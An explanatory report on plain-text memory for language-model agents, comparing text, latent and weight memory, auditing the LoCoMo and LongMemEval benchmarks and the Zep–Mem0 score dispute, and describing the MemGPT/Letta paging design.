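# Plain-text memory in language-model agents: how the designs work and how they score against latent memory

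## What text memory is and what it is compared with

A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop. The model produces a message, a search query or a piece of code, and the program acts on it and returns the result to the model as input for the next step. Agent memory is whatever the program keeps from earlier steps and sessions for later use. Most agents keep it as text that a person can read: notes, conversation logs, short statements of fact, files, code. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of storage as the most common and most studied form of agent memory. Researchers have also built memories out of numbers that people can't read directly, stored either in the model's weights or in internal states that the model loads. These may work better or cost less than text, but that has to be tested.

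### Why an agent needs memory at all

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights usually don't change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation, for example, lists a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, and marks fine-tuning, the usual way to adjust weights after release, as unsupported. What users tell the model doesn't change its weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as functions whose output depends only on their input, which makes them "memory-less between calls". A chatbot can seem to recall the previous message because the program sends the earlier conversation along with the new message.

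This works until the conversation gets long. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* guide compares it to working memory and states that the model's response counts toward the limit. GPT-6 Astra has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation lists a window of 1 million tokens for that model, which was released in September 2026, and 200,000 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500.

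Even when the whole history fits in the context window, one reason to build a memory system is the cost of sending that history every time. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for any prompt above 272,000 tokens. Sending a history of 900,000 tokens therefore costs $18, or $1.80 if all of it qualifies for the cheaper rate on cached input, and an agent may send it at every step. Sending only 3,000 well-chosen tokens costs $0.03.

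Long prompts also make models less accurate, so a larger window does not remove the need to choose what goes into it. Anthropic's engineers report that a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the window fills, an effect known as context rot. They find it in every model, though the decline is more gradual in some. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites related findings that models recall the middle of a long prompt less reliably than its beginning or end.

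An agent that runs for months will accumulate more history than any context window can hold. A common remedy is a rolling summary, in which the model periodically condenses the older part of the history and the program discards the original. Du gives the hypothetical example of an agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, its 350 turns have passed through at least three rounds of summary. An instruction given once on the first day, never to call the production database directly, may survive the first round, but details mentioned only once tend to vanish by the third. Du recommends also keeping the raw records in a store outside the prompt.

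### Writing, managing and reading

Du formalises agent memory as a loop with two equations. At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*ₜ, holds a memory *M*ₜ and has goals *g*ₜ. It chooses an action *a*ₜ:

*a*ₜ = π(*x*ₜ, *R*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ), *g*ₜ)

Here π is the policy, usually a language model with a prompt, and *R* is the reading step, which picks out the part of the memory that bears on the input. Then the agent updates its memory:

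*M*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

The new terms are *o*ₜ, the feedback from the environment, and *r*ₜ, any signal of success or failure. The step *U* covers both writing and managing. It could just append the latest message to a file, but Du expects a well-designed system to summarise, merge duplicates, resolve contradictions and sometimes delete entries. The two equations form a loop because the agent's actions determine what it stores, which then shapes its later actions. A single bad entry can therefore affect many later steps.

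Hu and colleagues divide the same cycle into formation (turning raw experience into candidate memories), evolution (fitting those into the existing store) and retrieval. The names vary between research groups, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) finds that almost all modern systems implement some version of these three operations.

Retrieval means choosing which stored items to place in the prompt. A system can search by keyword, let the agent run its own searches, or compare meanings using embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The system computes an embedding for each item when it stores it and for each question when it arrives, then returns the items whose vectors lie nearest to the question's. Du notes that such stores scale to millions of records but lose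 the relations between them: they can find the record most similar to a question about a cause, but that record may not contain the cause. A user's own words can also make a poor query. To answer "Why did that crash?", the system may need a log from two sessions ago that looks nothing like the question. Some systems therefore have the model rewrite the question before they search.

Text memory resembles retrieval-augmented generation, the established technique of fetching passages from a document collection to help a model answer, and the two share much of their machinery. Hu and colleagues distinguish them by where the contents come from. A classical retrieval system draws on a collection that others maintain, while an agent's memory is continually updated with the agent's own experiences. Hu and colleagues concede that this distinction has blurred.

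### An example: from Lisbon to Porto

An example makes the designs easier to compare. In March, a user tells a travel assistant that she lives in Lisbon and that it must never book her on a morning flight. In June, she says she has moved to Porto. She never mentions a sister. Months later, in a new session, three questions come up.

The first question is where she lives. The answer is Porto, and the system has to handle an update to get it right. If the store has kept both statements, they match the question about equally well, so the system can't use similarity of meaning to pick the later one. It must either use the dates or have replaced the March entry in June.

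A user may tell an agent never to book morning flights. If the agent's memory records only that she prefers afternoon departures, the agent can't recover her exact instruction and might book a 7 a.m. flight because it is cheaper.

The last question is about her sister's name, which isn't in the record, so the correct response is to say that she never gave it. Researchers call this abstention. It can be hard because a system that always returns its nearest matches will still return something, perhaps a remark about a family holiday, and the model may base a guess on it.

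### Three forms of memory

Hu and colleagues distinguish three forms of memory: token-level, latent and parametric. *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same division and defines each form in symbols. *MemOS* (2025) describes a software layer for managing agent memory, which it divides into plaintext, activation and parameter memory. The labels differ, but the forms are much the same: text memory, latent memory and weight memory.

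In text memory, on Zhang and colleagues' definition, a language model extracts a passage *m* from what the agent has observed, and the system stores the pair (*m*, Index(*m*)), where the index serves only to find the passage again. At question time the retrieved passage joins the prompt as ordinary words. A person who opens the store finds a line saying that the user moved to Porto in June, and can correct it with a text editor. (Hu and colleagues' "token-level" category is somewhat wider, since it also admits images and audio frames.)

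Weight memory stores what the agent has observed by changing the model's weights. The system computes a change Δθ from those observations and runs the model with θ⁰ + Δθ, where θ⁰ is the original weights. Developers often confine the change to a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model that otherwise stays frozen. The stored memory is matrices of numbers, so a developer can't find an entry such as "Porto" by reading them and in practice has to question the model to learn what it remembers. Hu and colleagues judge that writing into a model's own weights suits broad domain knowledge better than short personal facts, because each new memory requires retraining, which is costly and tends to damage older memories. Add-on modules reduce these problems somewhat, since a developer can remove or replace one without changing the base model.

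Latent memory stores internal representations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, an encoder turns a passage of *n* tokens into *L* vectors, where *L* is much smaller than *n*. Their own system sets *L* to 15, and their experiments split reference texts into chunks of 128 tokens. The vectors enter the model directly, where word embeddings would otherwise go. A person who opens the store sees arrays of numbers, as with weight memory, but each array belongs to a particular passage.

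| Form | What the agent keeps | How it reaches the model | What a person sees | How to correct the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text memory | Sentences, files, code | As words in the prompt | "Moved to Porto in June" | Edit the line |
| Latent memory | Vectors or saved activations | As input vectors or internal states | Arrays of numbers | Encode the new text and swap the vectors |
| Weight memory | Changes to parameters, often a small add-on | As part of the model | Matrices of numbers | Train again, or replace the add-on |

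*NextMem* is a partial exception to the middle row. Zhang and colleagues train a decoder alongside the encoder to turn the vectors back into the original passage, so an auditor could inspect the latent memory. But the reconstructed text may contain errors, and most latent systems have no such decoder.

*The Latent Space* (2026) argues for latent memory on the grounds that vectors hold knowledge compactly, carry it across sessions and preserve it more faithfully than text does. The argument is strongest for agents that work with images or move through physical space, because a verbal description of a screen or a room loses layout and continuity. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (2026) says that latent memory keeps fine detail and takes up less of the prompt, but remains largely opaque. The advantage is less obvious for a fact like the move to Porto, which the agent received as a sentence.

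### Embeddings and saved caches

Two common arrangements are close to the boundary between text and latent memory. The first is a store of text that the system searches through embeddings. The system uses the vectors only to find a passage, which it then puts in the prompt as text, and it could recompute the vectors from the text if they were deleted. Such a store is therefore text memory. Hu and colleagues classify it the same way, since their simplest kind of token-level memory includes text chunks together with the vectors that represent them.

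The second concerns the KV cache, the internal "keys" and "values" that a model computes for every token of a text and uses when it processes later tokens. A program can save the cache and reload it, so that the model doesn't have to process the same text twice. Surveys disagree about how to classify a saved cache. Hu and colleagues count a reused KV cache as latent memory. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (2025) put it under parametric memory. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a short-lived by-product of computation, and notes that surveys use the word "memory" for things at different levels of a system. Hu and colleagues' classification seems the most useful here, because saving a cache changes no weights and produces nothing that a person can read.

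In practice, though, systems often keep a saved cache alongside the text that produced it. *MemOS*, for example, converts plaintext passages that an agent uses often into caches. The cache is then a latent copy of a text memory. People can still inspect and correct the memory through the text, provided the system rebuilds the cache after each correction. If the agent changed "Lisbon" to "Porto" in its notes but kept loading the old cache, the file would show Porto while the model still worked from Lisbon. If a developer deleted the text and kept only the cache, the memory would be fully latent.

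Whether a memory is readable can also depend on who can decrypt it. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, OpenAI's compaction feature replaces earlier material with a shorter item that preserves the important state. The item is encrypted, and OpenAI describes it as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. Developers therefore cannot read what the agent has retained, so for them the item does not function as text memory, whatever it contains.

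### Why the comparison matters for oversight

People who supervise an agent can read its text memory to see what it has recorded about a user or a task, trace a decision to a particular entry, and remove entries that are wrong or should never have been stored. Han and colleagues rate memory stored outside the model as having the strongest support for tracking sources, setting permissions and logging deletions, and memory inside the model as having the weakest support for auditing and deletion. Hu and colleagues describe latent memory as a choice of performance and scale over interpretability, though they also count its low readability as a protection for sensitive data. If readable memory performs as well as unreadable memory, developers have less reason to give it up and lose little by keeping agents open to inspection. If it performs much worse, competition will push them towards memories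 that nobody can check. Speed and prompt length matter too, since a latent memory that only matches text on accuracy may still be faster or need a shorter prompt.

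## What LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure

Most comparisons of agent memories use two question-answering benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. In both, a system processes a long record of past conversations and then answers questions about them. Usually one language model, the reader, writes an answer from whatever the memory puts in its prompt, and a second, the LLM judge, marks that answer right or wrong against a reference answer. The score therefore depends on the reader and the judge as well as the memory.

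### LoCoMo

In *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) had pairs of language-model agents write LoCoMo's conversations. Each agent had a persona and a timeline of life events to talk about, and could send images and react to them. Human annotators then checked and edited the dialogues for consistency. The first release, in February 2024, had 50 conversations that averaged 9,000 tokens. For the August version, the team kept only the ten longest, as Maharana explained on GitHub. These average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, or about 40 pages of text, over up to 32 sessions.

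The ten conversations come with 1,986 questions in five categories. The counts below are from *AMA* (2026) and, for the adversarial category, *ATANT v1.1* (2026).

| Category | Questions | What a correct answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | Finding one turn |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Combining several turns |
| Temporal | 321 | Working out when things happened |
| Open-domain | 96 | Inferring something the speakers never stated |
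| Adversarial | 446 | Noticing that the conversation doesn't contain the answer |

*SwiftMem* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the questions: "Which recreational activity was James pursuing on March 16, 2022?" The reference answer is "bowling".

LoCoMo's official scoring counts the words a response shares with the reference answer. Precision *P* is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference answer, recall *R* is the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the response, and the score is F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). This penalises long answers. If a system replies "James was bowling on that day" and the reference answer is the single word "bowling", *P* is 1/6, *R* is 1 and F1 is only 0.29. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) counts a response as correct when F1 reaches 0.5. This correct reply would fail that test, so the benchmark adds an instruction to answer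 concisely. Many newer papers instead use an LLM judge, which can recognise a correct answer in different words.

Some LoCoMo questions test reasoning more than memory. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) cites one about what John's financial status might be. A memory system could return everything John said about money and still be marked wrong because the model answering the question drew a different conclusion. LoCoMo also has no questions designed to test whether a system handles changed information, such as the user's move from Lisbon to Porto.

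### LongMemEval

*LongMemEval* does test updates, and its conversations are between a user and a chat assistant. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from a list of 164 user attributes, such as commuting, pets and job promotions. For each attribute, Llama 3 70B wrote paragraphs about an imagined user's life and proposed questions with answers. Human experts kept roughly 5% of the 1,000 or so candidates for each question type and rewrote them. The final set has 500 questions.

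The team then hid the answers in conversations. They broke each answer into statements and had the model play both the user and the assistant in a chat where the user reveals one statement in passing. For example, the user might ask for help with car insurance and mention that the car is new. Annotators checked all of these evidence sessions and edited about 70% of them.

Each question has its own history, in which the evidence sessions sit among unrelated ones. Half of the unrelated sessions are simulated chats about other attributes, and the other half come from two public collections of chats with assistants. The benchmark has two standard lengths:

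- **LongMemEval-S** has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question.
- **LongMemEval-M** has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens per question.

Results on the two versions are not interchangeable, because a system has to search about 13 times as much text in M.

The questions cover details that the user or the assistant mentioned, the user's preferences, facts spread over several sessions, changes in the user's life, and dates. Wu and colleagues give "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?" as an example of a difficult time reference. A search by similarity of meaning would find restaurant recommendations from any weekend. Another 30 questions rest on a false premise, like the one about the sister whom the travel assistant's user never mentioned, and test whether the model declines to answer.

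Wu and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge, with separate instructions for different types of question. On questions about a changed fact, GPT-4o marks an answer correct if it gives the updated information, even if it also mentions the old. On questions about a number of days or weeks, it allows an error of one. The team compared GPT-4o's marks with those of human experts on 30 questions of each type, for two answering models. Agreement averaged 98% for one model and 97% for the other, and was at least 90% for every question type.

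Both benchmarks do little to test how well an agent builds up knowledge over many sessions. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, which introduces a competing benchmark, reports that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's can be answered from at most two earlier sessions. An agent that works with someone for a year may need to combine information from dozens of sessions and discard much of what it learned in the early ones.

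### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

Changing the reader alone can move a score by 20 points. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments on LongMemEval-M, three readers received the same ten best-matching sessions for each question. GPT-4o answered 70.0% of the questions correctly, Llama 3.1 70B 58.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 49.0%. Even when GPT-4o received only the evidence sessions, its accuracy also varied by up to 10 points, depending on the format of the sessions and whether the prompt told it to take notes before answering.

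Papers also use different parts of LoCoMo. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), like many others, drops the adversarial category and reports on the remaining 1,540 questions. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) also excludes questions about images, which leaves 1,501, while *MedMemoryBench* keeps all five categories. One reason to drop the adversarial questions is that they lack usable reference answers, as *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) notes. Another, given in *The Sleeping Agent*, is that the usual scoring rule awards a point whenever the model replies that no information is available, so a system can gain points by losing information. A system that stored nothing and always gave that reply would score 22% on the full set of 1,986 questions. But dropping the category also removes LoCoMo's only test of abstention.

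Some developers report retrieval recall, the share of the relevant passages that the search finds, as if it were answer accuracy. Hebb Mind's *LoCoMo* gives both figures for its memory system. The top ten results had a recall of 95.75%, but the model that read them answered 77.9% of the questions correctly. Higher recall doesn't guarantee better answers. When Wu and colleagues indexed sessions by extracted facts instead of by their full text, recall in the top ten rose from 78.3% to 81.4%, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 67.6% to 51.2%.

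The developers of MemPalace, another memory system, advertised a LoCoMo score of 100% as more than double Mem0's. Vectorize, which sells a rival product, objects in *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked* that the test set-up supplied all of the context. The objection is still valid, because a search that returns everything can't miss anything, so the score doesn't show how well MemPalace searches.

Judges' instructions also differ. The LoCoMo prompt printed in *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) allows the judge to treat "2022" and "Last year" as equivalent, depending on context. With a stricter prompt, the judge would fail some of the answers it passes with this one.

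### Errors in LoCoMo's answer key and judge

In *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), Penfield Labs examined both the reference answers and the usual judge. Among the reference answers to the 1,540 questions that most papers use, the auditors found 99 errors (6.4%) serious enough to affect scores. One reference answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The car's model appears only in a stock-photo search string that memory systems never receive. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the answer key gives the date of the Sunday. A further 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong person.

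A system that answered every question correctly would therefore match the answer key on only 1,441 of 1,540 questions, so Penfield Labs puts the ceiling at about 93.6%. A system can still score higher if it makes the same mistakes as the answer key or if the judge accepts answers that don't match the key.

In the second half of the audit, Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers with the prompts and settings used in published evaluations. GPT-4o-mini accepted 62.81% of them. It rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted nearly two-thirds of the vague answers that named the right topic and gave none of the details.

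Penfield Labs concludes that score differences below this 63% threshold are not interpretable, which goes too far. Suppose a system answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and the judge accepts a share *f* of its wrong answers. Its score is then

*a* + *f*(1 − *a*)

If *f* is 0.63 for two systems, a true difference of 10 points between them shrinks to 3.7 points, but the better system still scores higher. The problem is more serious when the systems fail in different ways. Suppose two systems both answer 70% of questions correctly, but one gives vague wrong answers, 63% of which the judge accepts, while the other gives specific wrong answers, 11% of which the judge accepts. The first scores about 89% and the second about 73%, a gap of 16 points between equally accurate memories.

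Other researchers have also found errors in the answer key. *Mnemosyne* (2025) had already reported inaccurate reference answers after a manual check and called for a panel of people to review the whole set. In *LazyMem* (2026), annotators found wrong reference answers for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions (6.1%), close to Penfield Labs' rate. *Ground Truth First* (2026) notes that the Penfield audit has not been peer reviewed, but that its materials are public and reproducible and that an open issue in LoCoMo's repository supports it.

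The evidence on the judge is more mixed. The *LazyMem* annotators also rechecked the judge's marks on real answers. On LoCoMo, they found that the judge had rejected some of LazyMem's correct answers but accepted no wrong ones. On LongMemEval, they found no marking errors for LazyMem. The 62.81% figure therefore shows how lenient a judge may be toward answers written to mislead it, but it is little guide to how often ordinary systems benefit from such leniency.

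LoCoMo Refined is a corrected version of LoCoMo with cleaned data and a stricter judge. In Tian and colleagues' tests, EverMemOS had the best judge score on LongMemEval-S but fell to 58.3% on LoCoMo Refined, behind their own SwiftMem at 61.5%. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) extends the original benchmark with questions that require an unstated connection. For example, a user who once mentioned adopting a rescue dog might later ask what pet food to buy. Penfield Labs found that Locomo-Plus keeps all 1,540 old questions, including the 99 with wrong answers.

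LongMemEval has had fewer complaints. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* mentions a few reports of wrong labels in the benchmark's repository. The S set now has an official cleaned version, so scores from before and after the cleaning are based on slightly different data.

### Mem0 against Zep

A dispute between two companies shows how these choices affect a published ranking. Mem0 and Zep both sell memory software for agents. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations, and Zep stores facts in a graph that records when they were true. The paper *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, April 2025) compared Mem0's system with Zep and other methods on LoCoMo and presented Mem0's as better. Zep scored 65.99%, and the best version of Mem0 scored about 68%.

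Zep claimed a score of 84% for its product. Mem0 recalculated it as 58.44% and, according to Atlan, alleged that Zep had mishandled the adversarial category. Zep now acknowledges in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that it miscalculated the score, and corrects it to 75.14%. It calls this a 10% lead over Mem0, but that is a relative figure, equivalent to about 7 percentage points.

Zep also lists faults in Mem0's test. The testers gave both speakers the role of the user, although the Zep feature they used is designed for one user and one assistant. They put dates in the message text instead of in the field that Zep reads, which could harm its answers about time. They also ran searches one after another instead of in parallel, which made Zep look slower but would not affect its accuracy. According to Hebb Mind, Mem0 replied that Zep had misconfigured Mem0's system.

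| Who reported the score | Zep | Mem0 | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025 paper | 65.99% | about 68% | about 73% |
| Mem0, recalculating Zep's claim of 84% | 58.44% | – | – |
| Zep, corrected post | 75.14% | – | – |
| Memori Labs | 79.09% | 62.47% | 87.52% |
| Zep, later product page | 94.7% | 91.6% | – |
| Mem0, later product page | – | 92.5% | – |

The last column is the full-context baseline, in which the reader receives the whole conversation with no memory system. It is the most informative column because no memory product can affect it. The baseline is more than 14 points higher in the test by Memori Labs, another vendor, than in the Mem0 paper. Differences in the readers, prompts or judges must account for that increase, which is larger than the gap between Zep and Mem0 that started the argument.

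Zep's complaints about how Mem0 set up Zep for the test are specific and plausible. Memori Labs also placed Zep well above Mem0, although it competes with both. Mem0 was right that Zep's 84% score was incorrect. Outsiders have had trouble checking either company's numbers. *ATANT v1.1* lists three reports from users who could not reproduce Mem0's LoCoMo results, and Hebb Mind cites a rerun that scored about 20%.

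Zep and Mem0 each still claim to lead. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* puts Zep ahead on the 1,540 questions and says that both systems ran with the same reader prompts and judge. The two companies' figures for Mem0 are now less than a point apart. Both products have changed since 2025, so some of the rise in scores is probably real improvement. But Zep's 94.7% is above the ceiling that Penfield Labs calculated. If the audit is correct and Zep used the original answer key, Zep was marked correct on at least 17 questions whose reference answer is wrong.

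### Does LongMemEval-S test memory or long-context reading?

Penfield Labs raises a different objection to LongMemEval-S, which it sees as a test of the context window. The benchmark's 115,000 tokens fit in the context window of most current models, so a system can answer without retrieving anything. The objection applies even more to LoCoMo, whose conversations are far shorter. Zep made the same point, noting that the full-context baseline beat every version of Mem0 in Mem0's own paper.

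A history may be hard for a model to use even if it fits in the context window. In tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the LongMemEval questions correctly with only the evidence sessions and 60.6% with the whole S history. Penfield Labs cites a test by the software company Mastra in which GPT-4o scored 60.20% with the full history and 84.23% with Mastra's memory system. Penfield Labs takes this 24-point gain as proof that the benchmark measures how well a system manages the context window, but choosing what a model should read is a large part of what agent memory is for.

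But the objection gets stronger as models improve. GPT-4o, from 2024, has a window of 128,000 tokens, which barely held the S history. A current model with a million-token window fits the history easily, and if it also reads long prompts more accurately, a memory system has less room to improve the answers. A LongMemEval-S score therefore needs a full-context baseline from the same reader for comparison. If the two scores are equal, the memory system has saved tokens without improving the answers.

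Those token savings can still matter. Mem0's *State of AI Agent Memory 2026* says that a system using 26,000 tokens per query, about the length of a whole LoCoMo conversation, is not viable in production. At GPT-6 Astra's input price, 26,000 tokens cost 26 cents, while the 6,956 tokens that Zep reports for Mem0 on LoCoMo cost 7 cents, not counting the cost of building the memory. A full LongMemEval-S history would cost $1.15 per question. Whether these costs are affordable depends on the task, so "not viable" is too sweeping.

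The objection mostly doesn't apply to LongMemEval-M. Its histories are 1.5 million tokens long, which exceeds the input limit of GPT-6 Astra, so a system has to select from them or compress them. They are still easier than a real user's history in one respect, because Wu and colleagues chose the unrelated sessions to avoid conflicts with the evidence. If someone has discussed five trips with an assistant, their history contains many similar passages that a system could mistake for the right one.

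### Comparisons that remain useful

Both benchmarks can still show whether one memory works better than another when the same reader answers from both and the same judge marks the answers with the same prompts. A wrong reference answer then usually loses both systems a point, and a weak reader lowers both scores. After the *LazyMem* annotators corrected the judge's errors, the two versions of LazyMem still ranked first and second on both benchmarks among the systems that had to find their own evidence. The remaining risk, identified in the Penfield audit, is that a lenient judge favours the system with vaguer answers. Checking a sample of each system's marks by hand would reveal this.

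Even under these conditions, small differences in score may be due to chance. A system that scores 80% on LongMemEval's 500 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points either way from chance alone. The same calculation gives 2 points for LoCoMo's 1,540 questions, but that is too small because the questions all come from ten conversations, and a system that handles one conversation badly can lose many points at once. Comparing two systems question by question reduces the uncertainty about the difference between them.

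Developers can also tune their systems to those ten conversations, since LoCoMo has no held-out set. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) acknowledges that all ten were visible while its method was being developed, and treats its LoCoMo results as evidence of stability across conversations, not of performance on new data. For LongMemEval-S, the researchers fixed their procedure before running all 500 questions.

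## Paging between the prompt and outside storage

*MemGPT* (Packer, Fang and colleagues, 2023) is older than both LoCoMo and LongMemEval, and many agents still use its central idea of letting the model manage the contents of its own prompt. The idea comes from operating systems. A computer's main memory is fast but small, so the operating system keeps most data on disk and moves blocks of it, called pages, into main memory when a program needs them. The program can then work with far more data than main memory holds. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to main memory and a database to the disk.

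In September 2023, Packer and colleagues calculated that, after 1,000 tokens of instructions, GPT-4's 8,000-token context window had room for about 140 chat messages and Llama 2's for about 60. Someone who talked to an assistant every day could fill either window within days.

### How MemGPT works

MemGPT divides its memory into five parts, three of them inside the prompt.

| Part | In the prompt? | Contents | Who changes it |
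|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Yes | How the memory works and which functions the model can call | Nobody, once the agent is running |
| Working context | Yes | Key facts, such as the user's birthday | The model |
| Message queue | Yes | A summary of older messages, then the recent ones in full | The program |
| Recall storage | No | Every past message | The program |
| Archival storage | No | Documents and longer notes | The model, or a developer who uploads files |

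The model changes its memory by writing function calls. To record a birthday, for example, it outputs a call to `working_context_append` with the text to add. The program checks the call, runs it and puts the result, or an error message, in the queue for the model to read. Other functions replace text in the working context or search the two outside stores by date, wording or embedding. The program returns long lists of results a page at a time so that they can't overflow the window.

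The model can also attach a flag to a function call that makes the program run the model again as soon as the function finishes. This lets the model search, read the results and search again before it replies to the user. Without the flag, the program waits for the next event, such as a user message or a timer.

As the conversation grows, the queue fills the window. At a warning level, for example 70% of the window, the program adds a notice that it will soon trim the history and that the model should save anything important. At 100%, the program removes a batch of the oldest messages. It then has the model write a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages, and puts the new summary at the front of the queue. The removed messages stay in recall storage.

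### The Lisbon example in MemGPT

Suppose the travel assistant from the earlier example runs on MemGPT. In March, when the user gives her city and her rule about morning flights, the model adds "Lives in Lisbon" to the working context but doesn't save the rule. The program still logs her whole message in recall storage.

In May, the prompt passes the warning level, and the model saves the details of a trip the user is planning. A few days later, the window is full, and the program removes the March messages. The new summary records only that she talked about her home and her travel preferences. In June, she writes that she has moved to Porto, and the model replaces "Lives in Lisbon" with "Lives in Porto". It can now answer a question about her city without searching.

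In October, she asks for a flight to Madrid. Her exact instruction is no longer in the prompt, but the summary mentions travel preferences, so the model searches recall storage for "flight". The search returns the March message, and the model looks for afternoon departures. If she then asks for her sister's name, a search for "sister" finds no earlier message, so the model can reasonably reply that she never mentioned it.

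### Who chooses what to fetch

In ordinary retrieval, the program chooses what to retrieve, usually by similarity to the user's latest message. A request for a flight to Madrid might bring back an old conversation about Madrid and miss the rule about mornings. In MemGPT, the model chooses whether to search, which store to search, what words to use and how many pages of results to read. If the first search fails, it can try different words. However, each search needs another call to the model, and the model may not search when it should.

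When a program asks for data that is on disk, the hardware detects that the data is missing from memory and the operating system fetches it. A language model gets no such signal, so the comparison with operating systems doesn't hold here. If the summary had left out travel preferences, nothing in October's prompt would have indicated that there was an instruction to look for. Du calls this problem "memory blindness" and considers the choice of what to move in and out the design's main weakness. Developers need detailed logs of memory operations to diagnose such failures, and Du finds that few systems keep them.

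Paging also lets an agent read messages that have left the window, which a rolling summary alone does not. The agent described in Letta's *ReAct Agents* documentation has only a rolling summary, and it can neither read those messages nor edit its memory. MemGPT's summaries lose details too, but the model can use them as clues to what is in the full log.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on chat and on documents. For the main chat test, they used conversations in which people played consistent personas over five sessions of about a dozen messages each. For a sixth session, a language model wrote a question that could only be answered from the earlier ones, such as where two friends went for lunch after surfing. The baseline models received a summary of the five sessions, while MemGPT could search the full record. An LLM judge graded the answers.

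| Answering model | Accuracy with a summary | Accuracy with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

These gaps overstate the benefit of paging. GPT-4 had room for 140 messages, and five sessions of a dozen messages total only about 60, but the researchers reported no baseline that read the whole conversation. They also told MemGPT to give its best guess, but told the baselines to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information. This favoured MemGPT because the judge was told to be generous and accept any answer that touched on the same topic as the reference answer, so guessing could earn points that abstaining could not. The results are good evidence that a searchable log beats a lossy summary, but they don't show whether it beats reading the whole conversation.

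The first document test used 50 questions that Wikipedia articles can answer. MemGPT and the baselines used the same similarity search, which often ranked the right article below the first dozen results. The baselines could read only as many articles as fit in the context window. MemGPT could keep requesting more pages of results, but it often stopped before the end. It did much worse with GPT-3.5, which was poor at calling functions.

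The other document test used 140 pairs of random identifiers, about 8,000 tokens in all. The model received one identifier and had to find its partner. In the harder versions, the partner was the start of another pair, so the model had to look that up too, with up to four levels of nesting. The researchers tried 30 arrangements of the pairs. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell to zero with one level of nesting, and GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo reached zero by three. MemGPT with GPT-4 was equally accurate at every level. MemGPT with GPT-4 Turbo began to fail with two levels of nesting because the model stopped looking too soon.

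All of these models are now obsolete, and a current one could fit every test conversation in its context window many times over. But the experiments showed that this kind of memory depends heavily on how well the model uses its tools, and this dependence has shaped the design's later development.

### From memory functions to folders of files

The researchers behind MemGPT founded a company, Letta, which now uses the name MemGPT for the design and Letta for its software. Letta has since replaced much of the original design. In October 2025, it introduced an agent that no longer needs a flag to run again or a special function to message the user, because newer models are trained to call several tools in a row and stop when they are done. Letta reported that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet performed significantly better with the new agent. The drawback is that developers see less of the model's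 reasoning, since the leading providers usually show only a summary of it, whereas MemGPT's prompts made the model write it out as text that developers could read and edit.

Letta then announced that it would replace special memory functions such as `core_memory_replace` with ordinary file operations. The agent's memory became what Letta calls a context repository, a folder of Markdown files (plain text with simple formatting marks) managed with git, which programmers use to track changes to code.

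The main argument for files is that models learn to handle them while training on coding tasks, so they tend to use file tools better than memory functions they have never seen. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) makes this argument, citing a GPT-4o mini agent that scored 74.0% on LoCoMo by searching the conversations as files. Piskala (2026), in *From "Everything is a File" to "Files Are All You Need"*, adds that a small set of operations can replace many specialised tools and that file edits leave a record that people can audit. He concedes that very large collections need an index and documents in other formats need conversion.

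The current version, which Letta's *MemFS* documentation describes, still resembles MemGPT.

| MemGPT in 2023 | Letta's file memory in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Working context | Files at the top of the folder, which load into every prompt |
| Archival storage | Files in subfolders, which the agent opens when it needs them |
| Recall storage | A separate conversation log with its own search |
| Special memory functions | Ordinary tools for reading, editing and searching files |

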